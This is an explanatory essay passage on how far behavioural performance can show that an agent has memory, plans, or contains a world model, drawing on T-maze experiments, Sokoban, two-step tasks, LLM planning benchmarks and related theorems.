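The theorem applies only to distinctions that the tests cover. If the arrow in the T-maze is sometimes red and sometimes blue, and no test depends on its colour, an agent can forget the colour and still have zero regret. Nayebi states explicitly that different sets of tasks make different internal structure necessary.

Even when a test covers a distinction between two histories, the agent may not need to remember it in full. If an outcome has a probability of 0.6 after one history and 0.9 after another, the best bet is the same after both, so the agent can treat the histories as identical. Nayebi constructed two environments in which the best bets always agree although the underlying probabilities differ. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) asks how much of the environment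 can be reconstructed from an agent's choices, but the memory theorem depends only on the bets.

The weights matter here as well. If confusable pairs with margins of 0.4 make up 4% of the draws, the theorem guarantees a regret of only 0.018. This is close to the 0.02 lost by forgetting in the T-maze example, and a small gain elsewhere could hide it just as easily. A low average regret is therefore evidence of memory only when the examiner knows that enough of the tests depend on memory.

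### Storing information and using it

A person who can't recall a name may recognise it at once on a list. The name was stored, but the person couldn't retrieve it without help. A T-maze score doesn't distinguish between failures of storage and retrieval. An agent that never stored the cue, one that lost it halfway, and one that still has it but doesn't use it at the junction can all score 0.5. Hendrycks and colleagues scored storage and retrieval separately, and GPT-5 got zero for storage but not for retrieval.

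Researchers can separate them in an artificial agent by examining its memory directly. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) estimates how much information about the cue an agent's memory held at each step of the corridor. A training run counted as successful only if the memory held the information throughout the corridor and the agent then turned correctly. With a one-bit cue, all eight runs of one version of the agent succeeded in a 5-step corridor, three in a 40-step corridor and five in an 80-step corridor. In the successful runs in the two longer corridors, the memory held 1.00 bits on average, the amount the task needs.

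Success didn't fall steadily with length, so the failures probably came from difficulty in learning to store the cue, not from a limit on how long the agent could hold it. *Memo* (2025) suggests why recurrent agents may find this hard. For an agent to learn that the cue matters, the training signal has to travel back from the reward through every segment of the corridor. An agent could therefore have enough memory for a task but never learn to use it.

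### Rereading instead of remembering

A Transformer whose context covers the whole corridor of a T-maze gets a perfect score because it can still attend to the cue. It resembles a student who takes the textbook into an exam and may give the same answers as one who learned the material. If only the answers matter, this difference is unimportant until the book is too long to bring. An examiner can create the equivalent situation for an agent by making the corridor longer than its context, as Cherepanov and colleagues recommend.

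An agent can also look at its surroundings again instead of remembering them. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes simulated agents in a T-maze where the cue is an object in a separate room. An agent with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the matching object. One with a 40% chance of losing its memory learned to look for longer. One with a 70% chance went back to look again after it seemed to have forgotten, and one with no memory guessed without looking.

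If there is no penalty for walking back, an agent that rechecks the cue can score nearly as high as one that remembers it. A penalty for each step would separate them, but it would also lower the score of an agent that remembers perfectly but walks slowly. Blocking the way back to the cue is a cleaner test of memory.

### Notes and the boundary of the agent

Long-term memory is hardest to measure through performance when an agent changes its surroundings so that it has less to remember. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that the environment can function as part of an agent's memory. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), Martin, Mince and colleagues tried to make this idea measurable.

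They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation occurred earlier. For example, a reader who finds a page with a folded corner knows that she has seen it unfolded before. They prove that when a history contains an artifact, one can drop at least one other observation from it without losing any information about what comes next, because the artifact already implies the dropped observation.

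External memory can be measured by the internal capacity it saves. An agent counts as storing memory outside itself if it does at least as well with artifacts as a larger agent of the same design does without them. In experiments, agents learned to find a goal on a 13 by 13 grid. A simple Q-learning agent with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward when it could see the shortest path marked on the ground than an agent with 64 weights per action earned without the path. By this measure, the path replaced up to 48 weights per action.

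This is weak evidence of memory, however. The researchers had drawn the path, so the agent could use it as directions but not as a record of its own actions. The simple agents with fewer weights also saw a smaller area around them, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of memory and vision. Neural-network agents that all saw the same area showed a similar effect in some comparisons, so differences in vision can't fully explain the effect.

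A better test used a gradually fading trail that the agent itself left behind. Agents with a visible trail generally earned more, but the saving in capacity was statistically significant at only one of the sizes tested. Nobody had rewarded the agents for leaving or following trails. Slime moulds also leave trails that affect where they go next, and some philosophers count these as external memory.

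If notes can replace memory, the result of a memory test depends on where the examiner draws the boundary of the agent. Suppose a robot in the T-maze carries a card. It sets the card to "left" or "right" at the start, then reads it at the junction and turns that way, so it always scores 1. The policy has a memory length of $T$ if the card is part of the robot, but only 1 if the card is part of the environment, because the robot then only has to respond to what it currently sees. In the second case, the correlation horizon also shrinks to 1, and by Cherepanov and colleagues' definition the task no longer involves memory.

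Nayebi's theorem depends on the same choice of boundary, because it compares histories that end with the same observation. With the card in view, the two histories in the T-maze end with different observations, so the theorem doesn't require the robot to remember anything. If the boundary includes the robot and the card, the theorem applies again, and the combined system has to keep the information somewhere. Performance can therefore show that a whole system retains information without showing which part retains it.

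Because of this ambiguity, Hendrycks and colleagues would treat a chatbot's saved notes differently from Burnell and colleagues. An examiner can measure memory both ways by testing the system with its notes and again after deleting them. In the T-maze, the robot would score 1 with its card and 0.5 without it, while an agent that kept the cue internally would score 1 both times.

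## Measuring planning through behaviour

We can test whether an agent relies on its notes by deleting them. Planning, which means comparing likely consequences before acting, is harder to detect because a performance measure uses only the agent's actions and their results.

### A search program and a stored table

Suppose a robot has ten moves to collect as much reward as it can from a grid of rooms. At each move it can go north, south, east or west, so there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences of moves. A search program with a map of the grid simulates every sequence, adds up the rewards for each and carries out the best one. Another program has a table of ten moves that someone copied from the search program's answer. Each move takes two bits to store, so the table takes up 20 bits.

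Both programs make the same ten moves, collect the same reward and have a regret of zero, but only the search program compares consequences. Repeating the test on the same grid wouldn't tell them apart. An agent's value in an environment depends only on the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ that it gives to each action $a$ after each history $h$. If two programs give the same probabilities after every history that can occur in a test, they have the same value in each of its environments, so they get the same total however the examiner weights the environments. They also get the same result on any other score that the examiner calculates from their actions alone.

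The examiner can detect a lookup table by trying a grid it has no entry for, unless the designer has stored an entry for every possible grid. With 20 rooms that can each be open or blocked, there are 1,048,576 possible grids, and a table with ten moves for each takes up only about 2.6 megabytes. With 100 rooms there are more than $10^{30}$ grids, and all the world's computers together couldn't store the answers. An agent that succeeds on grids drawn at random from so large a set is almost certainly not looking up the answers.

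An agent that does well on new grids might still not be planning. If most of the reward is in the north-east corner and few rooms are blocked, it could do very well with the rule "go north or east, whichever is open", which doesn't involve comparing any consequences.

### Three signs of planning in Sokoban

Planning can be defined by its effects. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) noted that many definitions require an agent to deliberate explicitly, usually by simulating possible futures. They asked whether such a definition should exclude a neural network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They left that question open and looked for three behaviours they would expect from any good planner: coping with new situations, learning from relatively little data, and doing better with more time to think.

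The main test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make a level impossible. The levels had four boxes on a 10 by 10 grid. The agent got a large reward for finishing a level, a smaller reward for each box on a target and a slight penalty for every step. It was "model-free", meaning it learned directly from rewards, without a built-in simulator or search procedure. Its network, DRC, processed each picture of the grid several times before every move and carried its internal state forward to the next move.

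Guez and colleagues compared it with other networks, including some designed with a built-in structure for planning. The table shows the percentage of new levels each network solved.

| Network | After 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network with no memory between moves | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, built to simulate futures | 21% | 84% |
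| ATreeC, built like a search tree | 1% | 57% |

The networks with a built-in structure for planning did worst. I2A's developers had earlier reported 90% under somewhat different training conditions, a score still below those of all three general-purpose networks in the table.

To test learning from little data, the researchers limited the number of levels the agent could practise on. With 10,000 practice levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on practised ones. A smaller version of the same network had a gap of 33.5 points. The agent could also solve levels with more boxes than it had trained on. With seven boxes, its success rate fell by 3.5 points, compared with 18.5 for the smaller version and 34 in earlier results for I2A.

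To test whether extra thinking time helped, the researchers made the trained agent do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level. It saw nothing new during this time, but its network kept running. The agent's success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve.

This is good evidence against a stored table, which gives the same answer however much time it has. It is weaker evidence of planning, because each kind of behaviour has other possible explanations. A good rule can also work on new levels, and the ResNet solved 96% of them although it couldn't carry a partly finished plan from one move to the next. Fast learning may come from a design that suits grids, which Chollet would call a prior. Extra steps might help a network interpret the picture rather than compare moves. A real planner can also fail the test of thinking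 time, since extra time doesn't improve the search program's answer once it has compared all 1,048,576 sequences.

Guez and colleagues claimed only that their agent showed many of the characteristics of a planner, and their results support this. Researchers have since sought a different kind of evidence by looking for plans inside the network.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

Psychologists face a similar problem with rats. A rat may press a lever because it expects a food pellet and wants it, or it may press out of habit because pressing has produced food before. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. As long as the pellets keep coming and the rat keeps liking them, the two look alike.

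The standard way to distinguish planning from habit is outcome devaluation, which Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* A rat learns that two levers produce pellets of different flavours. Away from the levers, the experimenter makes one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. The rat then returns to the levers, which no longer produce anything. If it predicts what each lever leads to, it should avoid the lever for that flavour. If it presses from habit, it should treat both levers alike, because pressing either one has never led to anything bad.

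The pellets must be withheld because otherwise the rat could taste the unpleasant pellet after pressing and learn from that to avoid the lever. Using two levers controls for general effects such as a loss of appetite, which would reduce pressing on both. Rats typically start out sensitive to the change but can become insensitive to it after long training, so the same animal can produce the same lever presses in two different ways at different times.

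*Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* describes a computer task called "slips of action", in which people first learn which response to each cue earns points. The experimenter then crosses out some of the outcomes to show that they now lose points. Anyone who keeps responding to the cues for those outcomes is probably acting from habit. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* reports an experiment by Gläscher and colleagues in which people learned where each choice led before they knew what any destination was worth. Once they learned the payoffs, they could choose well on the first attempt only by combining the two pieces of information, since no choice had yet earned them anything. They did this at first, but less and less as the task went on.

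The same idea separates the two programs on the grid. If the examiner moves the largest reward after someone has copied out the table, and gives both programs the new map, the search program finds a new route but the table still leads to the old room. The test works only because the table's designer didn't anticipate the change. A larger table with a list of moves for each possible reward location would also pass. Experimenters can be fairly sure that nobody has prepared the answers for an animal, but they often can't be sure of this with an AI system.

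### Rewards that come by an unlikely route

Devaluation gives one result per animal, and researchers wanted a test they could repeat hundreds of times. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task, which many other researchers have since used.

A person first chooses between two options. Option 1 leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and option 2 does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, each paying money with a probability that slowly changes.

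Suppose someone picks option 1, lands on the blue screen against the odds and wins. A person acting from habit is now more likely to choose option 1 again, because it was followed by a win. A planner reasons that the blue screen has turned out to be valuable and that option 2 is the better way to get there. If the planner had valued both screens at 0.50 and now values blue at 0.60, the two options are worth

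$$0.7 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.53 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.3 \times 0.50 + 0.7 \times 0.60 = 0.57$$

so the planner switches to option 2. The habit and the plan therefore recommend opposite choices after a win that came by the unlikely route.

Seventeen people each did 201 trials. On average, a win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected from habit, but the effect also depended on whether the screen they reached was the one that usually followed that choice, as expected from planning. Both effects were highly significant. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% for habit and 39% for planning. Brain scans gave some independent support, because activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had associated with habit learning, reflected a similar mixture. This activity reflected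 planning more strongly in people whose choices also did.

Yet planning hardly affects how much anyone wins in this task. Akam and colleagues simulated a planner and a simple habit learner, each with its best settings. The planner won on 55.7% of trials and the habit learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also showed no advantage for planning. Unlike the search program and the table on the grid, which act identically, the planner and the habit learner can be told apart by their choices, but not by their total rewards.

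### Habits that look like plans

Akam and colleagues also studied a simplified version of the task that is better suited to animals. The likely screen appears 80% of the time, and the second screen offers no choice. One screen pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they occasionally swap. An agent that always knew which screen was better would win on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of trials. The simulated planner won on 64.9% and the simple habit learner on 59.4%, so planning now earns more total reward.

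But this version makes it easier to mistake a habit for a plan. Under the usual analysis, even the simple habit learner seemed to take account of whether a screen was likely, although its program ignored this. When the habit learner chooses the better option, it tends to have a stronger preference for its choice, and it is also more likely to win by the likely route or lose by the unlikely one. It therefore repeats its choice more often after those events, as a planner would. The false sign of planning disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether each choice had been the better one.

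That correction doesn't help with a slightly richer habit, which uses the result of the last trial as a cue for the next:

| What happened last | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Win on the green screen | Option 1 |
| No win on the green screen | Option 2 |
| Win on the blue screen | Option 2 |
| No win on the blue screen | Option 1 |

This strategy is a table with four entries. After a win on the blue screen it always chooses option 2, just as a planner would, but without predicting anything. Except on trials just after a swap, it picks the better option 80% of the time and so wins about 61% of trials. An animal with enough practice could plausibly learn it. Researchers can still detect it by looking further back, because its choices depend only on the last trial, while a planner's also depend on earlier trials, with older ones mattering gradually less.

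Another agent in the study keeps a running estimate of which screen is better and has a fixed response for each possibility. Earlier trials affect its choices in much the same way as a planner's, and its winnings aren't significantly different. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting a mathematical model of each strategy to the choices and checking which fitted better. This method works only if the right strategy is among the candidates. If a researcher hadn't thought of this agent, the planner's model would have fitted best.

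*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that blocks these habits. From time to time the options swap destinations, so option 1 starts to lead mostly to the blue screen. An agent that always chooses option 2 after a win on blue now chooses the wrong option. A larger table with separate entries for each arrangement could solve this, provided the agent can work out which arrangement currently applies. The examiner could then add another change, but each change makes a habit harder to learn without making it impossible. People may also learn such habits through extensive practice. A second task normally disrupts planning, but after long training people can keep making the same planning-like choices despite the distraction.

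### Checking plans one action at a time

Developers of language-model agents often say that their systems plan, and usually support this with the proportion of tasks the systems complete. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) argues that completion rates are not enough evidence. An agent can reach its goal after an illegal step, and an agent that fails may have made a single mistake or never come close to the goal.

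They borrowed a stricter standard from automated planning, a branch of AI that studies programs for finding sequences of actions. A task has a starting state $s_0$, a set of goal states $G$ and a function $\gamma$ that gives the next state for every action that is possible in the current one. A plan $a_1, \dots, a_T$ is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the last state is a goal:

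$$s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t) \text{ is defined for } t = 1, \dots, T, \quad \text{and} \quad s_T \in G$$

Suppose block C is on top of block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. A robot arm can lift only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. A valid plan is to lift C off A, put C on the table, pick up A, and stack A on B. Picking up A first and stacking it on B is not a valid plan, because C is on top of A.

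A computer can check this mechanically for any plan. The researchers described each task to the language model in ordinary English and kept the formal version hidden for the checker. They then matched each ability that developers claim for their agents with something the checker could measure:

| Claimed ability | Measure |
|---|---|
| Working towards a goal | Share of solvable tasks with a valid plan |
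| Keeping track of the situation | Share of plans in which every action is possible |
| Looking ahead | Success, and length of the shortest valid plan divided by length of the agent's plan |
| Noticing and repairing mistakes | Change in success compared with a simpler agent |
| Looking before acting | Share of actions that follow a check of the current state |
| Recognising an impossible task | Share of impossible tasks that the agent identifies |

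Four language models attempted 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, once with each of nine methods, for a total of 1,800 attempts. The tasks involved stacking blocks, moving balls, delivering packages, managing computer servers and assigning hospital beds. Six of the methods required the model to write a complete plan in advance. The other three let it act step by step and inspect the situation at any time, but an impossible action ended the attempt.

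The best result fell from 77.5% of solvable tasks when agents wrote complete plans to 40% when they acted step by step. The researchers had proved that acting step by step should be no harder, because an agent could read the task, write a complete plan and then carry it out. They also allowed enough steps for this. Agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, even though their instructions advised them to check when unsure. Most failures came from attempting impossible actions.

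The models also rarely recognised impossible tasks, doing so in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They falsely claimed that no plan existed in just one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. A success rate on solvable tasks alone would not have revealed their difficulty recognising impossible ones.

One method, Tree of Thoughts, has the model propose several continuations of a plan, score them and keep the best. It resembles a search more closely than the other methods do. But it used about 22 times as many tokens (chunks of text a model reads and writes) as asking for a plan directly, and it lowered the success rate of three of the four models. A procedure that resembles planning therefore doesn't guarantee good plans.

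These results come from single runs of small or older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The researchers chose these models because they lack built-in training for long reasoning. None of the differences between methods was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Newer models do much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that some can write valid plans of more than 200 steps.

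### What a valid plan shows

A system is very unlikely to produce a long valid plan by luck, so such a plan shows that the system has somehow taken account of what each action requires and changes. The system may not have considered any alternatives, though.

One set of tasks in the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues involves a robot with two grippers that moves balls between rooms. Moving ten balls from one room to another takes at least 29 actions, but a program could produce all of them with a fixed routine: fill both grippers, move, empty them and go back for more. The researchers note that long plans of this kind repeat a simple pattern, while much shorter plans for stacking blocks can require more thought.

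A system could also have seen the plan before. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues replaced object names with random strings in the three well-known kinds of task, so "airplane_1" became "air_4f77ec", but kept the action names. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* describes a more drastic disguise that also hides the actions' meanings. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with the normal names and none with the disguised ones, so it seems to have relied heavily on familiar words.

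Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell only slightly when the names were disguised. It often recognised a puzzle from its structure, for instance Sokoban from the way things moved on a grid, which could have helped it to recall known strategies. But it didn't recognise four kinds of task, and on these it lost only 4, 1, 1 and 1 of the tasks it had solved with the original names. It also wrote much more reasoning before answering the disguised versions. Both findings suggest that it was working out at least some of the answers, though they don't show whether it compared alternative plans or applied general rules about what to do next.

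A system that produces an invalid plan may still have planned. For example, someone who carefully compares ten routes on an outdated map may choose one that crosses a closed bridge.

### Whether the process matters

Legg and Hutter would see no great problem in this, since they cared about what an agent achieves, not how. Their definition also has an advantage over a practical test because it covers infinitely many environments, and no finite table can hold the right answer for all of them. If planning helps an agent in an environment the table's designer left out, the agent gets credit for it there.

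However, the credit may be tiny because the environments left out are likely to be complex ones with little weight. An agent that used good rules instead of a table could earn the same credit without planning.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks it would be better to define intelligence in terms of cognitive processes, such as planning and abstraction, than in terms of behaviour. He considered it sensible to start with behaviour when many researchers were reluctant to discuss general intelligence at all, but thought the field could now do more. He would expect a cognitive definition to be much more useful for thinking about advanced AI, even if it ranked every possible agent in the same order as a behavioural one.

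He also accepted that the two could rank agents differently. People might trust a simple trading program because they can see that it isn't clever enough to cheat them, and it might then earn more than a cleverer program that nobody trusts. The simple program gets better results in that environment, but it seems odd to call it more intelligent. This example matters less for Legg and Hutter's full definition, since the cleverer program could make up the difference in other environments.

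Ngo's strongest point is that knowing how an agent works helps explain its results. A score can show that an agent succeeded on a thousand grids. Knowing that it searches would also explain why it succeeded, and would suggest that it can handle a new grid if its map is right, will fail if the map is wrong, and will take about four times as long with each extra move. Knowing that it uses a table would lead to quite different predictions. Such predictions are useful to anyone who has to rely on an agent in situations they can't test beforehand, as people nearly always do.

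But there is no agreed cognitive definition to use instead, and Ngo hadn't yet worked one out in detail. Such a definition would have to settle whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, a case Guez and colleagues raised, is itself planning. It would also have to specify how much comparison counts as planning, since a chess player who considers two moves and one who considers two million both compare consequences. Legg and Hutter's approach avoids these questions, and it is good enough for someone who only needs to choose the better of two agents for a known set of tasks.

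### Charging for time and storage

A possible compromise is to keep measuring performance but penalise agents for the resources they use, since the search program and the table make identical moves using very different amounts of resources.

Penalising only computing time has the wrong effect if the aim is to give credit for planning. The table would score higher because it only looks up ten moves, while the search program simulates over a million sequences. A penalty for storage favours the search program once there are enough grids. If the search program is 10,000 bits long, it stays that length for any number of grids, not counting the maps that the examiner supplies, while the table needs 20 bits per grid. The table is therefore larger than the search program when there are more than 500 grids.

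Levin's measure of complexity adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. If each simulated sequence counts as one step, trying all 1,048,576 of them adds 20 bits. Storing the ten best moves also takes 20 bits. For a single grid, searching for the moves therefore adds as much complexity as storing them, leaving aside the rest of each program. For 1,000 grids, the table of moves needs 20,000 bits, while the search program's total is about 10,030, because running a thousand times as long adds only ten more bits.

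In 1998, Dowe and A. R. Hájek similarly suggested that the Turing test should require a machine to have a compressed representation of what it talks about, which would rule out a giant table of answers.

These penalties restore the distinction between searching and looking things up, but only when there are many situations to cover. They also reward any program that performs well with few resources, whether or not it plans. The rule "go north or east, whichever is open" is shorter than the search program and far faster. On any set of grids where it finds the best route, it would beat both the search program and the table under every penalty.

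An examiner also has to decide how much to penalize a system for taking longer. On the hardest Sokoban levels, a version of the network that Guez and colleagues trained solved 80% in less than 48 minutes. A program that combined a small network with an explicit tree search solved 94% but took ten hours. The first network scores higher only if the examiner deducts more than about 1.5 percentage points per hour.

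Penalising an agent for the time and storage it uses requires information that behaviour doesn't fully provide. An examiner can time an agent's answers, but a lookup table could be built to delay its replies. To find out how much an agent stores, the examiner generally has to look inside it, and could then check directly whether the agent runs a search.

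## What performance proves about an agent's internal structure

If an agent performs well enough, it may be possible to prove that it must contain certain information without looking inside it. This is useful when, for example, the developer keeps the agent's details private. Nayebi proved this for memory by showing that an agent with low regret must distinguish between histories that call for different bets. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, had already proved a similar result for world models, meaning information that can be used to predict the effects of the agent's actions. They also showed how to extract this information from the agent's choices alone.

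### Agents that can pursue many goals

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always observes the current one. The agent can get from any state to any other. If it takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, which never changes. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities, with a limit on the error in each.

The examiner gives the agent goals instead of rewards. The simplest goal is to reach a particular state, either in the next step or eventually. The examiner can also combine goals into a sequence, or offer several sequences and accept any of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

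An agent $\pi$ now chooses each action from the goal as well as the history. It counts as capable, with failure rate $\delta$, if for every goal up to depth $n$

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi')$$

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, the agent being assessed must achieve it at least 60% of the time. This limits regret, the shortfall from the best possible result, to a fraction $\delta$ of that result. The limit doesn't depend on the agent's design or training.

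### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a robot faces a closed door that opens on 70% of pushes. An examiner wants to find this number but can only give the robot goals and watch what it does. One suitable goal can be met in two ways. The robot can step left and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or step right and then have it open more than $k$ times in ten. The robot closes the door whenever it opens. It can't influence how often the door opens, so it does best by choosing the likelier alternative, and its first step shows which one it chose.

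| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

As the examiner raises $k$, a perfect agent switches from right to left at 7, the median number of openings. The examiner subtracts one half and divides by ten to get an estimate of 0.65. With 100 pushes, the agent switches at 70, and the estimate is 0.695.

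For a less capable agent with a $\delta$ of 0.5, either alternative is good enough when $k$ is 6 or 7, but the agent still has to step right when $k$ is 5 or less and left when $k$ is 8 or more. Its first switch therefore comes at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate is between 0.55 and 0.75. The examiner obtains the whole world model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

Richens and colleagues proved that the error for each probability is at most

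$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each push adds two sub-goals and the first step adds one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. For a transition that happens half the time, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.224 |
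| 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Unless $k$ is close to the median, thousands of pushes make one alternative nearly certain and the other nearly impossible, so an agent that chose the wrong one would almost always fail. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must therefore contain an accurate model if it can maintain that rate on very long goals.

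The bound is less useful for rare events. If a transition happens 1% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 and a goal depth of 101 can be wrong by 0.02, which is twice the probability, so the agent might not represent the transition at all. Richens and colleagues expect this, because an agent with limited foresight only needs to know about the more common effects of its actions.

### Why agents with one-step goals escape

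An agent's performance on goals that it must achieve with its next action doesn't show that it has information about these probabilities. Suppose a robot has two buttons and must light a lamp with its next press. It should press the first button if the buttons work 90% and 60% of the time, respectively, and also if they work 20% and 10% of the time. It can therefore act perfectly in both cases without any information that distinguishes them.

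Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance on all one-step goals puts no limits on any individual transition probability. Their proof uses environments where every action has the same effects. Every policy is then optimal for these goals, whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't rule out any value.

The choices still contain some information. When an optimal agent presses the first button, the examiner learns that that button is at least as likely as the second to light the lamp. But the examiner has no scale on which to measure either probability, whereas the repeated pushes in the door example provide one.

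### Extracting models from trained agents

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. They then used a simplified version of the procedure to extract a model from each agent's choices. The table shows the average error in the extracted probabilities.

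| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The errors fell with more experience and with deeper goals, though greater depth soon stopped helping. The remaining error probably came from the agents themselves. In ten thousand steps, an agent sees each combination of state and action about 100 times. If five results are equally likely, estimating their probabilities from 100 observations gives a typical error of about 0.03, close to the procedure's error.

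The theorem gave no guarantee for these agents, because each failed completely at some goals. The procedure still worked, which suggests that low average regret may be enough in practice.

However, Richens and colleagues designed the agents to learn an explicit world model and use it to choose their actions. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that an examiner can recover a model from behaviour when the agent has one. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that an agent built without a model must acquire one.

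### Agents that adapt to changed environments

A year earlier, Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem about agents that face changes in their environment instead of new goals. They showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

Together, the two theorems imply that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose that pressing a switch turns on a heater and its indicator light at the same moment. To achieve any goal with the switch, a robot only needs to know that both come on together. If someone unscrews the bulb, the robot also needs to know whether the heater depends on the light or the light on the heater. It usually can't work this out from transition probabilities, because they describe how one state follows another, not how the parts of a single state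 affect each other.

Nayebi points out that transition probabilities also can't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Imagine two machines that each toss a hidden coin and then display heads or tails. The first displays the result of the toss. The second displays the result if the player presses button A and the opposite if the player presses button B. Each button gives heads half the time on both machines, so their transition probabilities are identical. But if a player presses A and sees heads, pressing B instead would have given heads on the first machine and tails on the second. An agent could perform perfectly on all the goals without containing the information needed to tell these machines apart.

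### When an agent does well only on average

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never falls below a certain standard on any goal and never chooses at random. Few real agents meet the first condition, and many learning algorithms produce agents that don't meet the second. Nayebi's version of the theorem assumes only low average regret and allows random choices.

It uses the same kind of goal as the door example. Let $n$ now be the number of attempts, which Nayebi calls the goal depth, and let $\bar\delta$ be the average regret over all transitions and all values of $k$. The average error in the extracted model is then at most

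$$\frac{t_\gamma}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)} + O\!\left(\frac1n\right), \qquad t_\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}, \quad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

As in the memory theorem, the margin $\gamma$ separates near coin tosses from choices with a clear answer. The theorem holds for any margin between 0 and 0.5. With a margin of 0.25, $t_\gamma$ is 1.73 and $c(\gamma)$ is 0.67. If the average regret is 0.02, the two leading terms are:

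| Goal depth | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.030 | 0.203 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.047 |

The smaller terms in the proof add about 0.035 at a depth of 100 and almost nothing at 10,000.

Deeper goals don't reduce the second term. An agent with low average regret could be perfect on most transitions and completely wrong about a few, and harder goals that involve other transitions wouldn't correct those errors. In the worst-case version, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, because the agent has to meet the standard on every transition.

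A limit of 0.047 is also weaker than it looks, because a model that gives every transition a probability of zero can meet it. In an environment with 100 states, the probabilities of the 100 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.01, which is also that model's average error. An agent could also have an average regret of about 0.01 by always choosing the alternative with fewer successes, provided it can carry out the attempts. It would be right about nearly every transition because most transitions never happen. The same proof would work if the examiner gave more weight to transitions that do happen, and low regret would then be much better evidence of a world model.

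Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know if it can't observe the full state of its environment. For this case, Nayebi uses a lottery as the scale. The agent can bet on an outcome or take a ticket with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the outcome to a 65% ticket but prefers a 75% ticket to the outcome, it treats the outcome's probability as somewhere between the two. With $K$ evenly spaced tickets, the average squared error is at most

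$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

With ten tickets and an average regret of 0.01, this is 0.0225, or a typical error of 0.15. The lottery works even for outcomes one step ahead. The earlier theorem therefore doesn't apply to one-step agents only because their goals never involve comparing an outcome with known odds.

### Having a model and planning with it

The theorems don't imply that a capable agent must plan. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's policy contains a world model, which a planner needs, and not that the agent uses the model for planning.

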